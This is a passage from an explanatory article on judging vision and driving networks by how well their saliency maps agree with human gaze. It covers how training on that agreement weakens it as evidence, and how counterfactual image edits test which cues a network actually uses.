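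Some networks trained with a penalty that pulled their saliency maps towards the garment or away from everything else. Others trained on extra copies of the pictures that showed only the garment. The researchers tested all of them on pictures in which the cue was random. The penalties raised the share of saliency on the garment by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy by at most 1.6 points. The extra copies raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points but improved the saliency maps less. The copies helped least against the tint, which also covers the garment.

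In one test with the coloured square, the researchers combined all their methods. The network came to rely more on the garment, and its maps also shifted towards the garment, but they became less faithful. Dembinsky and colleagues explain that the maps seem to have shifted further than the network's behaviour did. The network still responded to the square to some extent, and the new maps understated this.

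A small calculation shows what such training does to the score as evidence. Suppose half of a developer's networks reason soundly, and that 80% of the sound ones and 30% of the unsound ones score high on agreement. The probability that a high-scoring network is sound is then

0.5 · 0.8 / (0.5 · 0.8 + 0.5 · 0.3) ≈ 0.73

If 95% of the sound networks and 90% of the unsound ones score high after gaze training, the same formula gives a 0.51 probability that a high-scoring network is sound, so a high score is almost no evidence of soundness. The training may also have made more of the networks sound, but showing that would require another test, such as letting them drive. When Biswas and colleagues ran that test, the network with the greatest overlap with human gaze drove worst.

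Agreement with gaze regains some of its value as evidence if the developer measures it with a saliency method unrelated to the one in the penalty. In experiments by Dembinsky and colleagues, the maps improved most under gradient methods similar to the one in the penalty, and less under methods that cover up parts of the picture.

Agreement with human gaze is even better evidence when the model wasn't trained for it. Sarch and colleagues took the model trained without gaze and rewarded it mainly for right answers. Its accuracy rose from 64.2% to 68.8%, and its agreement with gaze rose from 0.71 to 0.99, which suggests that getting better at the task brought it closer to human gaze. But the model that had copied every fixation gained 9 points of accuracy from the same rewards, and its agreement didn't change.

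### What gaze is good for

Recording gaze takes less work than having experts mark every frame. Researchers can also record it for rare events, because people can watch hundreds of recorded near-crashes in a laboratory. Using gaze as a reference also doesn't require anyone to guess in advance which false cue a network has learned.

Bang and colleagues show how useful that can be when scores are averaged over a whole test set. Their human reference was an outline of the relevant object instead of gaze. They trained two networks to recognise handwritten digits in pictures with a coloured square in the corner. The square's colour identified the digit in one network's training pictures and was random in the other's. Both networks were over 98% accurate on pictures where the colour identified the digit, but the brightest point of the saliency map was on the digit in 70% of pictures for the network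 trained with random colours and in 5% for the other. When the colours no longer matched the digits, the accuracy of the network trained with matching colours fell to 46%.

They got a similar result with smiles after training a network on photographs in which nearly all the smiling people had black hair. The biased network was 94% accurate on test photographs with a similar bias, but its map was never brightest on the mouth. An unbiased network's map was brightest there 26% of the time. Since 26% would look poor by itself, the comparison between the networks is more informative than either number.

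The method worked because the false cues lay outside the object. A network that recognises apples by their red colour would score well, as the researchers note, and so would the one that relies on the traffic-light pole. Among 195 image-recognition networks, Bang and colleagues found some accurate ones with low agreement and some inaccurate ones with high agreement. The scores also depended on the saliency method. One overlap measure ranged from 0 to 0.2 with plain gradients and from 0.1 to 0.6 with Grad-CAM. Transformers scored lower than convolutional networks, partly because their maps are blocky. The safest use is therefore to compare similar networks with the same method. If a new version of a planner's agreement with gaze is much lower than the old one's on the same thousand braking scenes, its developer has a reason to investigate, even if the driving score hasn't changed.

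Gaze can also help a developer decide which frames to inspect, and the map doesn't have to be faithful for this. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. The highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answer, but they would help people spot its errors. Jacovi and Goldberg use the example to warn against treating usefulness as a sign of faithfulness. By the same reasoning, a low agreement score could be a useful warning as long as low scores coincide with errors.

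Whether frames with low agreement contain more faults has to be measured. In the accident videos that Ryu and Wallraven used, agreement with human gaze hardly differed between segments with high and low accuracy. If 10,000 frames contain 100 faults, a random 500 would contain about five. If the 500 frames with the lowest agreement contain 20, checking them finds four times as many faults as checking a random 500.

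### What an intervention adds

Kim and Canny blank out one bright blob in the network's attention map at a time to test whether the steering prediction changes. Blanking out a blob made no difference to the prediction for 62% of the blobs in one set of recordings and 58% in another.

The network predicted only steering, so the test could count a red light as irrelevant however much it matters for braking. Blacking out one blob at a time also misses redundant cues. If either of two lane markings is enough to steer by, covering one doesn't change the predicted steering.

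A developer can run the same test on the places where drivers looked, by covering them and seeing whether the car's action changes. This doesn't require a map from the network. But covering the whole traffic light can't distinguish the network that uses the lamp from the one that uses the pole. For that, the developer has to change one thing at a time. The table gives invented planned speeds for the two networks, in km/h.

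| Picture | Network that uses the lamp | Network that uses the pole |
|---|---|---|
| Red light on a pole | 10 | 10 |
| Light and pole both erased | 40 | 40 |
| Lamp changed to green | 40 | 10 |
| Pole erased, red lamp left | 10 | 40 |

Editing a picture can itself disturb a network. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) includes a control for this. The researchers used an image editor to remove one object from each picture, and ran pictures through the same editor with instructions to change nothing. Removing an object shifted the models' answers more than editing alone did. A driving test could subtract the effect of editing alone. If turning the lamp green raises the speed by 30 km/h and editing alone raises it by 2 km/h, the change in the lamp accounts for 28 km/h.

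The study also compared the effect of each removal with the written explanations of eight vision-language models. The explanations sometimes left out an object whose removal had shifted the answer a lot, and mentioned objects that had made little difference. But the edits needed a lot of filtering, and only 36% of the candidate pictures from one dataset and 41% from the other passed the automatic checks. Agreement scores are much easier to compute over thousands of frames, so a developer could use them to choose which scenes to edit.

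An intervention shows what a network responds to, but not whether it should. If a planner slows down whenever a parked van is in view, someone still has to decide whether slowing down is right. Careful drivers' gaze is some evidence on that question, as are traffic law and crash records.
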